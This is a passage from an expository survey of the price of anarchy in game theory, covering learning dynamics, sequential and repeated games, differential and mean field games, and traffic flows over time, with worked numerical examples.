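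Players who keep cycling through different choices can do much better than players at equilibrium. Suppose three players sit in a circle and each chooses heads or tails. A player who chooses tails earns 10 if the next player chooses heads, a player who chooses heads earns 1 if the next player chooses tails, and a player who matches the next player earns nothing. In the only Nash equilibrium, each player chooses heads with probability 1/11, and their expected total is 30/11, or about 2.73.

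If the players instead switch one at a time, they enter a cycle of six outcomes. In each outcome, one player earns 10, another earns 1, and the third has a match and wants to switch. The total is always 11, the optimum, so the price of sinking is 1, although the PoA and the PoS are both 4.03. Biggar and Shames credit Kleinberg and colleagues with showing that welfare on such a cycle can exceed equilibrium welfare by any factor.

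The opposite also happens. In the valid utility games mentioned earlier, every equilibrium guarantees at least half of the optimum, but players who take turns choosing best replies can fall far below that. The price of sinking can therefore be far above or far below the price of anarchy.

### How little the absence of regret rules out

The extension theorem covers players who never settle, provided they have no regret. Piliouras and colleagues show that such players may still behave foolishly. Suppose two drivers each choose between two roads, and a road takes one minute if one driver uses it and two minutes if both do. Each driver can also make a pointless stop of 0.4 minutes. Stopping is a strictly dominated action, meaning that another action is better whatever the other driver does.

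Suppose the drivers use different roads, swap roads every round and always stop. Each trip takes 1.4 minutes. A driver who always took the same road without stopping would meet the other driver half the time and need 1.5 minutes on average. Neither driver has any regret, and their play is a coarse correlated equilibrium in which both choose a dominated action every time.

Piliouras and colleagues design learning algorithms to reach this outcome. Each follows a stored schedule as long as its travel times match a stored list, and otherwise switches permanently to a standard no-regret algorithm. Ordinary learners need not behave like this. Under replicator dynamics, the odds of stopping rather than not stopping on a given road fall over time t in proportion to e^(−0.4t), so the stops disappear. The efficiency guarantee also holds throughout, as the drivers take 2.8 minutes in total when 2 would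 be possible, a ratio of 1.4.

Meeting the 5/2 guarantee is only weak evidence that players are behaving sensibly. If ten equal jobs all choose the same one of two identical machines, the total cost is 100, which is twice the optimum of 50 and so within the guarantee. Yet each job has a cost of 10, when choosing a machine at random would have given it an expected cost of 5.5 whatever the others did.

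Stricter standards of regret rule out dominated actions but not erratic play. A player has no swap regret if it could not have gained by replacing every use of one action with another. Piliouras and colleagues construct a game with six players, each with two actions, in which replicator dynamics meet this standard while the players' choices vary chaotically. The chaos requires three pairs of players to start with identical probabilities. In simulations, differences of about 0.00001 were enough to end the chaos, and play then settled into one of several regular cycles.

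### Drivers who overreact

With many small drivers, all equilibria have the same total travel time, so unstable equilibria and bad selection are not a concern. But drivers can overshoot. Suppose that two identical roads have delay x⁴ when they carry a share x of the traffic. An even split is both the equilibrium and the optimum, so the PoA is 1. Each day, drivers compare the two delays, and the odds x/(1 − x) of using the first road are multiplied by

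exp(−a · [x⁴ − (1 − x)⁴]),

where a is the size of the learning step. If 98 per cent of drivers start on the first road and a = 4, its share falls to 55 per cent the next day and to almost exactly 50 the day after. If a = 8.44, it falls to 2 per cent, then returns to 98, and so on. The average delay is then 0.90 instead of 0.0625, or 14.5 times the optimum. No equilibrium of any network with delays of degree 4 has a ratio above 2.15.

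For delays of degree p, Piliouras and colleagues prove that the even split becomes unstable once a exceeds 2^(p+1)/p, which is 8 for degree 4. Play then swings between two lopsided splits from almost every starting point. As a grows, the average cost approaches 2^p times the optimum, or 16 times for degree 4.

This swing is regular, but chaos appears in another of their examples, where one road has a fixed travel time of 2/3 and the other becomes much slower once its share of traffic passes 70 per cent. With a different learning rule and a fixed step size, the second road's share can go from 10 to 70 to 90 per cent and back to 10. Li and Yorke proved that a rule with such a three-step cycle also has infinitely many irregular paths. The average travel time over the three days of the cycle is 1.68 times the optimum, compared with 1.33 times in equilibrium.

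The swinging drivers do not satisfy the no-regret condition, so the classical bounds for learning do not apply to them. In the first example, a driver who always used the same road would have an average delay of 0.46 instead of 0.90, and at least some commuters would probably notice this. Smaller steps also solve the problem, as the run with a = 4 shows.

Piliouras and colleagues reply that drivers cannot be expected to choose the right step. If drivers respond to absolute delays, the effective step a grows with the p-th power of total traffic. When p is 4, doubling the traffic multiplies a by 16, so a learning rate that is safe on a quiet road can cause swings on a busy one. They also cite work showing chaos when groups learn at different rates. The result is therefore a good reason to test how fast routing software reacts, but it gives little information about how far travel times on an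 actual road exceed the optimum.

Learners may also look ahead instead of only reacting to past costs. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) had agents based on the language model Gemini Pro bid for shares of a resource. Over repeated runs, pairs of agents learned to keep their bids low and came close to the highest possible joint payoff instead of the Nash equilibrium. But these agents' instructions had pointed out the benefit of low bids and suggested punishing exploitation. Agents told to maximise only the current round's payoff converged to the equilibrium.

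## Games played in turns or repeated

Looking ahead is useful only if the other players can respond to what a player does, which they cannot do when everyone chooses at once. If players instead move one after another, or play the game repeatedly, some equilibria disappear and new ones become possible.

### Moving in turn

Suppose two players each need a machine. One machine costs 1.1 and the other costs 2, and players who use the same machine split its price equally. If they choose at the same time, both using the expensive machine is an equilibrium, as in the earlier example with links priced 1 + ε and n.

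Now suppose player 1 chooses first and player 2 sees the choice. We can solve this game by backward induction, which starts from the last move. If player 1 has taken the cheap machine, player 2 pays 0.55 by joining and 2 by not joining. If player 1 has taken the expensive machine, player 2 pays 1 by joining and 1.1 by not joining. Player 2 will therefore join in either case, so player 1 will pay 0.55 with the cheap machine or 1 with the expensive one, and takes the cheap one.

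Nash equilibrium alone does not guarantee this result. Suppose player 2 threatens to use the expensive machine whatever happens. If player 1 believes this, the expensive machine is player 1's best choice too, and player 2 never has to carry out the threat. Neither player gains by changing strategy alone, so the strategies form a Nash equilibrium. *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (2026) describes such non-credible threats as a basic weakness of Nash equilibrium in games with several stages. In 1965, Reinhard Selten proposed subgame perfect equilibrium as a remedy. It requires the strategies to form an equilibrium from every point of the game, including points that play never reaches. Player 2's threat fails this test because carrying it out against a player on the cheap machine would give player 2 a cost of 2 instead of 0.55.

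In *The Curse of Simultaneity*, Paes Leme, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2012) defined the sequential price of anarchy as the cost of the worst subgame perfect outcome under any order of moves, divided by the optimal cost. They argued that many bad equilibria depend on players all making the same poor choice at once, which is unlikely if they choose one by one.

When n players share the prices of machines, choosing in turn rather than all at once lowers the price of anarchy from n to at most Hₙ, the nth harmonic number, provided no player ever faces a tie. Consider the machine that would be cheapest per player if everyone able to use it did so. None of those players can ever pay less than this. The last of them to move will therefore join if the others have. Knowing this, the second-to-last will join if those before them have, and so on back to the first. The same argument then applies to the remaining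 players and machines.

No bound below Hₙ is possible, because the earlier example in which players leave a shared link for private ones has only one equilibrium, and the players reach it whatever order they move in. Moving in turn therefore removes the loss from settling on a worse equilibrium in these games, but not the loss from incentives.

This result depends on players looking ahead. Suppose ten players can each pay 1 for a private machine or share one that costs 1.1 in total. If they look only at current prices, they all take private machines and pay 10 in total, but if they look ahead, they all share and pay 1.1.

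Paes Leme and colleagues also studied jobs whose running times differ between machines, where the social cost is the time at which the last job finishes. In their consensus games, players choose red or blue and incur a cost for each player who chooses the other colour, while in cut games they gain from each such player.

| Game | PoA, simultaneous | Sequential PoA without ties | Sequential PoA with ties |
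|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing machine prices, n players | n | Hₙ | at least (n + 1)/2 |
| Scheduling n jobs on m machines | unbounded | at least order n, at most order m · 2ⁿ | at least 2^(order √n), at most 2ⁿ |
| Consensus | unbounded | 1 | 3, counting agreement as a payoff |
| Cut | 2 | between 2 and 4 | 3 |

The consensus result has a short proof. If everyone so far has chosen red, the next player can expect a positive cost from blue but zero cost from red, since later players will reason the same way.

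The last column comes from *Some Anomalies of Farsighted Strategic Behavior* (Bilò, Flammini and colleagues, 2015). Paes Leme and colleagues had stated that the bound for sharing machine prices still holds with ties, but with ten players the later lower bound is 5.5, which exceeds H₁₀ (about 2.93).

### When foresight makes the outcome worse

In congestion games, moving in turn can also remove the good equilibrium. In a game adapted from *The Sequential Price of Anarchy for Affine Congestion Games with Few Players* (de Jong and Uetz, 2019), player 1 can use resource a or b, and player 2 can use b or c. A lone user has a delay of 1 on a, 0.9 on b and 1.7 on c, and two users of b have a delay of 1.8 each. If the players choose at the same time, there are two pure equilibria. In one, player 1 takes a and player 2 takes b, for an optimal total delay of 1.9. In the other, player 1 takes b and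 player 2 takes c, for a total of 2.6. If player 1 moves first, player 1 takes b because player 2 will then choose c, and the total is 2.6.

If player 1 moves first, only the second can happen. Player 1 takes b to save 0.1, knowing player 2 will then prefer c at 1.7 to sharing b at 1.8. As the costs of b and c for a lone user approach 1 and 2, the ratio approaches 3/2, the worst possible for two players with affine costs. If player 2 moves first, the outcome is optimal.

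| Players, affine costs | PoA, simultaneous | Sequential PoA |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 1039/488, about 2.13 |
| 4 | 2.5 | above 2.55 |
| 2 drivers with the same origin and destination | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| n drivers with the same origin and destination | below 2.5 | at least order √n |

De Jong and Uetz found the ratio for three players by linear programming, after proving that a worst case needs at most 4,095 resources, with at most 2, 3 and 7 actions for the three players. A fourth player would need up to 43 actions, which raises the number of resources to 2⁵⁵ − 1. Correa and colleagues proved that the ratio grows without limit as the number of players increases, even when all drivers have the same origin and destination. This disproved De Jong and Uetz's conjecture that it would stay below 5/2 for any number of players.

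In a small version of the construction, drivers pass through four districts, each with many parallel roads. The delay on a road is a quarter of the number of drivers using it, and links with no delay let a driver take several roads in one district. A driver who used one otherwise empty road per district would have a total delay of 4 × ¼ = 1. In the bad equilibrium, all but the last 80 drivers use two roads in every district and share each with one other driver, so each has a total delay of 4 × 2 × 2/4 = 4.

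Drivers keep to this wasteful plan because later drivers would punish anyone who did not. If a driver takes only one road per district, the next drivers join those roads until each has four users, and the offender's cost is still 4. Each punisher shares a road with the offender in only one district and has a road to itself in the other three, so its cost is 1 + ¾ = 1.75. A driver who refused to punish would have a cost of at least 2, because later drivers would break ties by choosing its roads. The threats are therefore credible. With enough drivers the ratio approaches 4, and in larger versions of the network it can exceed any limit.

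The same network also has an optimal subgame perfect equilibrium, and the bad equilibrium depends on how drivers break ties. *The Curse of Ties in Congestion Games with Limited Lookahead* (Groenland and Schäfer, 2018) illustrates the effect with two travellers who can either ride the metro for 6 minutes or cycle and then walk. There is only one bike, which takes 3 minutes with one rider and 5 with two. The walk takes 1 minute by the short route or 2 by the scenic route.

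The traveller who chooses second may join the first on the bike if the first plans the short walk, but take the metro if the first plans the longer, scenic walk. Either choice takes the second traveller 6 minutes, so this is rational. The first traveller then needs 6 minutes with the short walk and 5 with the scenic walk, and so chooses the scenic walk, which would never be sensible if both chose at once. If the metro took 5.9 minutes, the second traveller would always leave the bike to the first, who would take the short walk.

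Groenland and Schäfer show that in simple networks without ties, every subgame perfect outcome is also an equilibrium of the simultaneous game, so the ordinary bounds apply. It remains open whether ruling out ties is enough to limit the loss in all networks with a common origin and destination. Ruling out ties does not prevent all harm from foresight, since the first player in the game with resources a, b and c faces no tie. Later moves matter less in set packing games, where players claim sets of items that later players cannot take from them. *The Quality of Equilibria for Set Packing Games* (2017) shows that every subgame perfect outcome of these games is an equilibrium of the one-shot game, and that the sequential price of anarchy is 2.

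### How hard it is to look ahead

Backward induction is simple in principle, but each added player multiplies the number of cases to check. Paes Leme and colleagues prove that finding a subgame perfect outcome is PSPACE-complete for congestion games and for scheduling on different machines. This means the task is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with moderate memory and unlimited time. Their proof starts from logical statements of the form "there is an x such that for every y there is a z" and builds a game in which players set the variables in turn and other jobs act as the gates of a logical circuit.

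The problem is NP-hard even with two drivers. Correa and colleagues construct networks in which the first driver wants to use every road in a certain set, because any road left empty would attract the second driver. The best way to do this is to take a route that visits every place exactly once, if one exists. Deciding whether one exists is a classic hard problem. When the drivers choose simultaneously, an efficient method finds a pure equilibrium.

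Real players may therefore look only a few moves ahead, as some experiments suggest. Groenland and Schäfer model players who anticipate a fixed number of later movers. They find that looking further ahead does not always help, but that in some cost-sharing games only complete foresight guarantees the optimum. In the network with the bike, players with no foresight reach an equilibrium of the simultaneous game, while players with complete foresight may not.

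### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Players can also respond to one another when a game is repeated. Suppose two players repeat the prisoner's dilemma with no fixed last round and see each other's choices after every round. As before, each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a lone defector gets 4 while the other gets nothing. A payoff in the next round is worth δ times the same payoff now, where the discount factor δ lies between 0 and 1. Multiplying the discounted sum of payoffs by 1 − δ turns it into an average per round, so a payoff of 3 in every round is worth 3.

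Let both players cooperate until somebody defects, and defect forever after that. A player who cooperates gets 3. A player who defects gets 4 once and 1 in every later round, for an average of

4(1 − δ) + δ = 4 − 3δ.

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting if 3 ≥ 4 − 3δ, which means δ ≥ 1/3. The threat is credible because defecting is the best reply to a player who always defects.

No other pure strategies can sustain cooperation at a lower discount factor. Defecting gains a player 1 in the current round whatever the other player does, and a defector can always secure 1 per round afterwards. A player therefore cooperates only if they expect an average of at least 1/δ from the next round on, which is more than 3 if δ is below 1/3. The two players cannot both expect more than 3, so they never cooperate in the same round. Their total is then at most 4 in any round, and since each can secure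 1, neither can expect more than 3, so neither ever cooperates.

Once δ reaches 1/3, the price of stability falls from 3 to 1. The price of anarchy stays at 3, because defecting in every round is still an equilibrium and no player can get less than 1 on average. In terms of PoS × spread, the loss changes from 3 × 1 to 1 × 3, so it now comes from the choice of equilibrium rather than from incentives. Players can now sustain an agreement to cooperate, which would fail in a single round.

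### The folk theorem

The general result is the folk theorem, so called because game theorists knew it long before anyone published it. A player's minmax payoff is the lowest payoff the other players can force on it when it responds as well as it can. By mixing or alternating outcomes of the one-shot game, players can reach various combinations of average payoffs. Any such combination that gives every player more than its minmax payoff is an equilibrium outcome of the infinitely repeated game if the players are patient enough.

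In the simplest proof, the other players hold a deviator to its minmax payoff forever, but this may hurt them too, so the threat may not be credible. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, prove the result for subgame perfect equilibria by making punishments temporary and punishing anyone who fails to carry them out. Their proof covers all two-player games. With more players, it requires a condition that allows the punishers to be rewarded afterwards.

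Pai, Roth and Ullman (2014) point out in *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* that the folk theorem can be read optimistically, as good news about the best equilibrium, or pessimistically, as bad news about the worst. When the earlier game of yielding and insisting is played once, its equilibria have totals of 9 and 9.33 and the optimum is 12, so the PoS is 1.29 and the PoA is 1.33.

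If patient players repeat this game, yielding in every round is an equilibrium, which brings the PoS down to 1. Another equilibrium is a cycle of five rounds in which both insist and get 0, then three in which both yield and get 6 each, for an average of 2.25 each. If a player breaks the cycle, the opponent insists from then on, and the player can get only 2 per round by yielding. This punishment is credible because one player insisting and the other yielding is an equilibrium of the one-shot game. Similar cycles bring the average arbitrarily close to 2 each, so the PoA rises towards 12/4 = 3. Compared with the one-shot game, repetition raises the total payoff in the best equilibrium by less than a third and can lower it in the worst by more than half.

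### A known last round

If both players in the prisoner's dilemma know that round 100 is the last, both will defect in it whatever happened before. Their choices in round 99 then have no effect on round 100, so they defect in round 99 too, and so on back to the first round. The PoS is again 3, for any known number of rounds. *Applications of Repeated Games in Wireless Networks* (2015) states the general theorem that if a one-shot game has a single equilibrium, the game repeated a known number of times has only one subgame perfect equilibrium, in which the players play the one-shot equilibrium in every round.

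The argument fails if the one-shot game has several equilibria. In the earlier version of the prisoner's dilemma, mutual withdrawal is a second, worse equilibrium, worth ½ to each player. Over ten rounds without discounting, the players can cooperate for eight rounds and defect in the last two, under the threat that both will withdraw for the rest of the game if anyone departs from this plan. A player who defects in round 8 gains 1 but loses ½ in each of the last two rounds, and so is no better off. Defecting earlier leaves the player worse off. The players' total is 52 out of a possible 60, so the PoS is at most 1.15.

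Doubt about the other player can also restore cooperation. Fudenberg and Maskin suppose a small chance that a player is "crazy" and follows some fixed rule, which gives the others a reason to protect or respect a reputation. They show that, with the right choice of rule, a long but finite game can produce approximately any outcome the folk theorem allows. A known last round therefore gives a definite prediction only if the players have no such doubts.

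### Actions that nobody can see clearly

Punishment also requires players to notice that someone has deviated. Pai and colleagues study games in which players see only a noisy signal of what the others did, such as an approximate count of how many chose each action. In a large group, one player's action barely changes the signal, so it barely changes how the others will behave later.

Suppose payoffs run from 0 to 1 and one player's switch changes the probability of any signal by at most a small fraction ε. The switch then changes that player's average future payoff by at most about ε. With a discount factor of δ, the player will forgo an immediate gain g only if (1 − δ)g ≤ δε, so g can be at most εδ/(1 − δ). If ε is 0.001 and δ is 0.9, the largest such gain is 0.009. The players must therefore be close to an equilibrium of the one-shot game in every round.

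The limit depends on patience, however. If δ is 0.999, the same formula allows sacrifices of almost 1 and so rules out very little. The result applies best to large groups with poor information about individuals. If Pigou's drivers learn only the approximate traffic on each road, they cannot tell that one commuter has gone back to the narrow road, so meeting every day does not help them keep to the planner's split. The result applies less well to two firms that can see each other's prices, because each can tell when the other changes its price.

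A deviator may also escape punishment by leaving. *Beyond Symmetry in Repeated Games with Restarts* (2025) studies this possibility. If a defector in the prisoner's dilemma could always find a new partner who starts by cooperating, it would earn 4 in every round. One remedy is for every new pair to defect in its first round and cooperate afterwards. A player who later defects and leaves then gets 4 once but must go through another first round of mutual defection, so it gains nothing by doing this if δ is at least ½. At δ = 0.9, the first round of defection lowers each player's average payoff from 3 to 2.8.

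### Players who can renegotiate

Defecting forever after one offence hurts both players, so they might prefer to forgive it and cooperate again. If they expect to do so, the threat of permanent defection no longer deters anyone. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, call an equilibrium weakly renegotiation-proof if no possible continuation of play under it is worse for both players than another.

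Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma passes this test with a different punishment. The offender has to cooperate for one round while the other player defects, and then both cooperate again. The victim gets 4 in that round, so has no reason to forgive the offender early. The offender's average payoff under the punishment is 3δ. Refusing would give the offender 1 now and the same punishment in the next round, for an average of (1 − δ) + 3δ², which is no higher than 3δ if δ is at least 1/3. Under the same condition, a player gains nothing by defecting in the first place. Farrell and Maskin's short reply, *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium* (1989), reports van Damme's proof that renegotiation leaves the required discount factor unchanged.

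In other games renegotiation has more effect. In stone, scissors, paper, suppose a win earns 1 point and a loss or a draw earns nothing. If the game is played once, both players choose at random in equilibrium, for an expected total of 2/3 against an optimum of 1. Patient players could avoid draws and take turns winning, but Farrell and Maskin show that no such arrangement is weakly renegotiation-proof, because any punishment that keeps one player's payoff low also keeps the other's low. The PoS is therefore 1.5 with renegotiation and 1 without it. Such games are exceptional. *Efficient Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Evans and Maskin, 1989) proves that almost all finite two-player games have a weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium on the Pareto frontier if the players are patient enough.

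None of this removes the worst equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Players who always defect have no other continuation to switch to, so constant defection is weakly renegotiation-proof and the PoA stays at 3. Farrell and Maskin's stronger version also excludes an equilibrium if another weakly renegotiation-proof one is better for both players. When players are very patient, this leaves only outcomes on or very near the Pareto frontier. The least efficient of these gives one player about 3.67 and the other about 1, so the PoA falls from 3 to about 9/7, or 1.29. This result assumes that players can talk after every round and always agree on an improvement when one exists, which is more plausible for two firms than for the large groups in the minimum-effort experiments.

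## Games in continuous time

In a repeated game, players face the same payoffs in every round. In a fishery or on a congested road, what they do now also changes what they face later, because it leaves fewer fish or a longer queue. Differential games model this in continuous time. They have a state x(t), such as a fish stock or the length of a queue, which all players move through their controls uᵢ(t):

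dx/dt = f(x, u₁, …, u_N, t).

Each player has a running cost that can depend on the state and on everyone's controls, and tries to keep its total over time low.

An open-loop strategy is a plan for the whole period, fixed at the start. A feedback strategy is a rule that sets the control according to the current state. If nothing random happens, a planner does equally well with either, because the planner can work out the whole path in advance. For competing players the choice matters, since under feedback strategies each player's actions change what the others do later. In *Prices of Anarchy, Information, and Cooperation in Differential Games*, Başar and Zhu (2011) measure the difference with a price of information. Here it is the cost of the worst open-loop equilibrium divided by the cost of the worst feedback equilibrium, counting only feedback equilibria that are subgame perfect.

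### Many users of one queue

In their main example, N computers send data through the same link. The state x is the amount by which the queue exceeds its target length, and uᵢ is the amount by which computer i exceeds its allotted sending rate. So dx/dt = Σuᵢ, and each computer minimises

∫ (x² + uᵢ²) dt.

All of them benefit from a shorter queue, but a computer has to slow down to shorten it.

Suppose the queue's excess starts at x₀ and every computer follows the rule uᵢ = −cx. The excess then shrinks at rate Nc, and each computer's cost is x₀² · (1 + c²)/(2Nc). This cost is lowest at c = 1, where it equals x₀²/N, the social optimum. For any other c, the ratio of the cost to the optimum is (c + 1/c)/2.

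To find the equilibrium value of c, suppose one computer removes slightly more from the queue at the start. This raises its cost by 2cx₀ per unit removed, but lowers its running cost by 2x per unit for as long as the reduction lasts.

With open-loop plans, the others do not react and the reduction is permanent. The benefit is ∫2x dt = 2x₀/(Nc), and setting it equal to the cost gives c = 1/√N. With feedback rules, the others see a shorter queue and slow down less, which undoes the reduction at rate (N − 1)c. The benefit is then 2x₀/(Nc + (N − 1)c), and c falls to 1/√(2N − 1).

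| | c | Cost per computer, in units of x₀² | PoA, N = 2 | PoA, N = 10 | PoA, N = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimum | 1 | 1/N | – | – | – |
| Open-loop equilibrium | 1/√N | (N + 1)/(2N√N) | 1.06 | 1.74 | 5.1 |
| Feedback equilibrium | 1/√(2N − 1) | 1/√(2N − 1) | 1.15 | 2.29 | 7.1 |

Even with fixed plans, the computers do too little, because each ignores the benefit to the others. Feedback makes this free-riding worse, because when one computer does more, the others respond by doing less. With 100 computers, if one reduces the excess, the other 99 undo that reduction almost as fast as the excess itself disappears.

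The price of information here is 0.92 for two computers and 0.86 for three, and it approaches √2/2, or about 0.71, as the number of computers grows. By the exact formulas, the cost with two players is 8 per cent lower under open-loop strategies. Başar and Zhu state that open-loop strategies do better only with three or more players, but that threshold comes from an approximation for large populations.

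For large groups of unequal players, they prove that the price of information lies between 0.71 and 1.41 when the state does not grow or shrink by itself. It must be close to 0.71 whenever their approximation is accurate. The amount above 0.71 is proportional to a weighted average of the players' individual influence divided by the total influence of all players, and the approximation assumes that no player has more than a tiny share of that total.

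The model has no random shocks, so this result does not mean that network software should ignore the queue. After a sudden burst of traffic, an open-loop plan would still be dealing with the old queue. The PoA also rises even though more computers empty the queue faster. A single computer has a cost of x₀², while each of 100 in the feedback equilibrium has a cost of 0.07x₀². If each computer's effect on the queue is divided by N, the cost with 100 computers is 7.1x₀², but the PoA is the same.

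### Fish stocks and pollution

Feedback does more damage in a simple fishery. Suppose the stock grows by 5 per cent a year before fishing, and two fishers value their catch by its logarithm and discount the future at 3 per cent a year. The optimum is to catch 3 per cent of the stock a year in total, so that it grows by 2 per cent. If both fishers fix their catches permanently at the start, they can reach this optimum in equilibrium, since each knows that the fish it leaves will still be there. If each instead catches a fixed share of the current stock, each takes 3 per cent a year in equilibrium, or 6 per cent in total, and the stock shrinks by 1 per cent a year. Each leaves fewer fish because it expects the other to catch part of what they grow into.

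This assumes that each fisher's catch is proportional to the stock. Başar and Zhu prove that the queueing game, too, has only one feedback equilibrium, but their proof covers only linear rules. Nonlinear rules can produce many more equilibria, as Dockner and Long showed in *International Pollution Control* (1993) for two countries that share a stock of pollution.

Suppose the countries emit E₁ and E₂, and the stock P changes according to dP/dt = E₁ + E₂ − P. Each country's payoff at any moment is 100Eᵢ − Eᵢ²/2 − P²/4, discounted at rate 0.1. An extra unit of emissions gains a country 100 − E and adds a unit to the stock, which does P/2 of damage to that country at each moment. Let m be the change in the other country's emissions in response to one more unit of stock. The extra stock then shrinks at rate 1 − m, and once the stock has settled, equilibrium requires

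100 − E = (P/2)/(1.1 − m).

A planner would count the damage to both countries, which gives 100 − E = P/1.1.

| | Other country's response m | Settled stock | Payoff per country | Planner's payoff relative to this |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | – | 71 | 1,660 | 1 |
| Best nonlinear feedback | just under 0.5 | just over 75 | 1,641 | 1.01 |
| Open-loop | 0 | 105 | 1,122 | 1.48 |
| Linear feedback | −0.19 | 113 | 876 | 1.89 |

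(The payoffs are those after the stock has settled, so the last column is not the full PoA, which would also include the path to that point.)

With linear rules, a country that pollutes more can expect the other to pollute less, which encourages both to pollute. Under the best nonlinear rules, a rise in the stock near the target leads both countries to emit more, so neither wants to cause one. This works like a punishment in a repeated game, although the countries react only to the stock and need not know who raised it. The response m must stay below 0.5, or the two reactions together would make any extra stock grow. As the discount rate falls to zero, the lowest stock that such rules can sustain approaches the planner's.

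The loss in the linear equilibrium therefore comes largely from the choice of equilibrium, although it looks like a pure incentive problem if one considers only linear rules. But the good equilibria are less robust than they appear in the table. The rules that support a stock near 75 work only from about that level upwards. They could bring a higher stock down to 75, but they provide no way for two countries that start with clean air to stop there.

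### Crowds in which nobody matters individually

Mean field games are the continuous-time counterpart of traffic models with many small drivers. Each of infinitely many players has a state, often subject to random shocks, and a cost that depends on the distribution of all players' states. In equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to the distribution that all the strategies produce. *Price of Anarchy for Mean Field Games* (Carmona, Graves and Tan, 2018) studies models with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, which have explicit solutions. The planner in these models chooses one rule for all players.

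A player in equilibrium takes the players' average position as given, while a planner also counts how changing it affects everyone's costs. The PoA is 1 if these effects sum to zero. Suppose each player controls its own speed, and its running cost is half the sum of its speed squared and (x − sx̄)², where x is its position, x̄ is the average position and s is between 0 and 1. If s = 0, the average doesn't affect costs, so equilibrium is optimal. Equilibrium is also optimal if s = 1, when players want to be close to the average, because shifting the average harms players on one side of it as much as it helps those on the other.

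In between, players move too fast. Let everyone start at position 1 with s = ½. Each moves towards half the average, but as they all move, the target moves away from them. They approach zero at rate √(1 − s) = 0.71, while the planner would choose 1 − s = 0.5. The PoA is

(2 − s)/(2√(1 − s)),

or 1.06 for s = ½ and 1.74 for s = 0.9. It grows without limit as s approaches 1, but only because both costs approach zero. Random shocks that hit players independently add the same amount to both costs, since neither the planner nor the players can average them away. Like any added constant, they bring the PoA closer to 1.

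### Impatient players

The planner and the players may also value time differently. In *On the Effect of Time Preferences on the Price of Anarchy*, Li, Dimakis and Courcoubetis (2025) consider a large group of agents who choose one task after another forever. A task takes longer when more agents compete for the same resources. The agents maximise the present value of their rewards, but the planner wants the highest average reward per unit of time.

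Without discounting, the price of anarchy is 2. For example, 100 couriers can each wait at a shopping centre or work elsewhere. The shopping centre supplies 100 orders an hour, each of which takes almost no time to deliver. Elsewhere, each courier can deliver one order an hour. If all 100 wait at the shopping centre, each gets one order an hour and none gains by leaving. But if a few couriers delivered all the shopping centre's orders and the rest worked elsewhere, they would deliver almost 200 orders an hour in total instead of 100.

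With exponential discounting, in which a reward after time t is worth e^(−βt) times as much as one now, the PoA is infinite for every β above zero. Suppose β = 1, and each agent can repeat either a task that takes 1 unit of time and gives a reward of 1, or one that takes 10 units and gives a reward of 1,000. The present value of repeating the short task is 0.58, and that of repeating the long task is 0.05, so everyone chooses the short task, although the long one yields 100 times as much per unit of time. Longer tasks can make this ratio arbitrarily large.

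With power-law discounting, which divides a reward after time t by a power of t, the PoA is again 2, provided there is an equilibrium in which agents always choose tasks in the same proportions. This is because an extra delay matters less the further away a reward is, so an agent who sticks to one pattern of choices forever has to care about the average reward. If the discounting is strong, such an equilibrium may not exist, because agents would want to begin with quick tasks and switch to slower ones later.

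The infinite ratio is little evidence of conflict between the agents. In the example with two tasks, the agents don't interfere with each other, and a planner who discounted as they do would also choose the short task. The whole loss comes from judging their choices by a more patient standard than their own.

### Traffic that forms queues

The earlier bound of 4/3 for road traffic assumes steady traffic. But a rush hour has a beginning and an end, and drivers who set out early can delay those behind them. In models called flows over time, every road has a fixed travel time and a capacity, the number of cars it lets through per hour. Any cars beyond that number queue at the entrance. Cars leave a single origin at a constant rate, and each driver correctly foresees every queue and takes the route that reaches the destination first. Each driver's arrival time is the same in all equilibria, so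 the price of anarchy equals the price of stability.

The usual measure of cost is the time until the last car arrives. Suppose 4,000 cars set out within an hour on a main road with two stretches. The first stretch lets through 2,000 cars an hour and the second 1,000, and neither takes any time when there is no queue. Drivers can also take a three-hour bypass from the start or a two-hour bypass from the junction between the stretches. In equilibrium every car stays on the main road, and the last one arrives four hours after the first sets out. Either bypass would have brought the last car in no earlier and any other car later. If 1,000 of the cars that reach the junction in the first hour took the bypass there, the last car would arrive after three hours, so the PoA is 4/3.

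With suitably chosen stretches and bypasses, the ratio rises to 1.42 for three stretches and 1.53 for nine, and approaches e/(e − 1), or about 1.58, as more are added. Correa, Cristi and Oosterwijk (2019), in *On the Price of Anarchy for flows over time*, prove that the ratio cannot exceed this value if cars enter the network at the same rate u in equilibrium and in the optimal plan.

Let T be the time at which the last car arrives in equilibrium. The proof starts by showing that T exceeds the optimal time by at most Q/u, where Q is the total number of cars in the queues, with each queue counted at the earliest moment the last driver could reach it. In the example, 2,000 cars are queued on each stretch and u is 4,000 an hour, so Q/u equals the hour lost.

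The next step limits Q. Suppose drivers who leave a minute apart arrive r minutes apart. Each road on a route multiplies the gap between them by some factor g, and the queue there grows by a share 1 − 1/g of the cars that take it. This share is at most ln g. The factors along a route multiply to r, so their logarithms add up to ln r, and all queues together grow by at most u · ln r per hour of departures. Those cars arrive over r hours, so the growth per hour of arrivals is at most u · (ln r)/r, which is never more than u/e. Therefore Q is at most uT/e and the time lost is at most T/e, so T is at most e/(e − 1) times the optimum.

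If the network consists only of parallel roads, each route has a single queue and the logarithm is unnecessary. The growth per hour of arrivals is u(1 − 1/r)/r, which is at most u/4, so the bound becomes 4/3. This matches the bound for steady traffic with affine delays and is again exact.

The condition on u matters because the best plan may let cars in more slowly than drivers want to enter. Ramp meters, the traffic lights on motorway slip roads, can do this, and the theorem then guarantees that drivers who choose their own routes need at most 1.58 times the optimal time. To extend the bound to roads without such control, Correa and colleagues proposed a monotonicity conjecture, which states that letting the same number of cars in faster never makes the last one arrive later. The conjecture is false. *Optimizing the Steady-State Travel Time of Nash Flows over Time* (2026), by Dahlmeier,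 Paschmanns and colleagues, reports that Correa posted a counterexample in October 2026.

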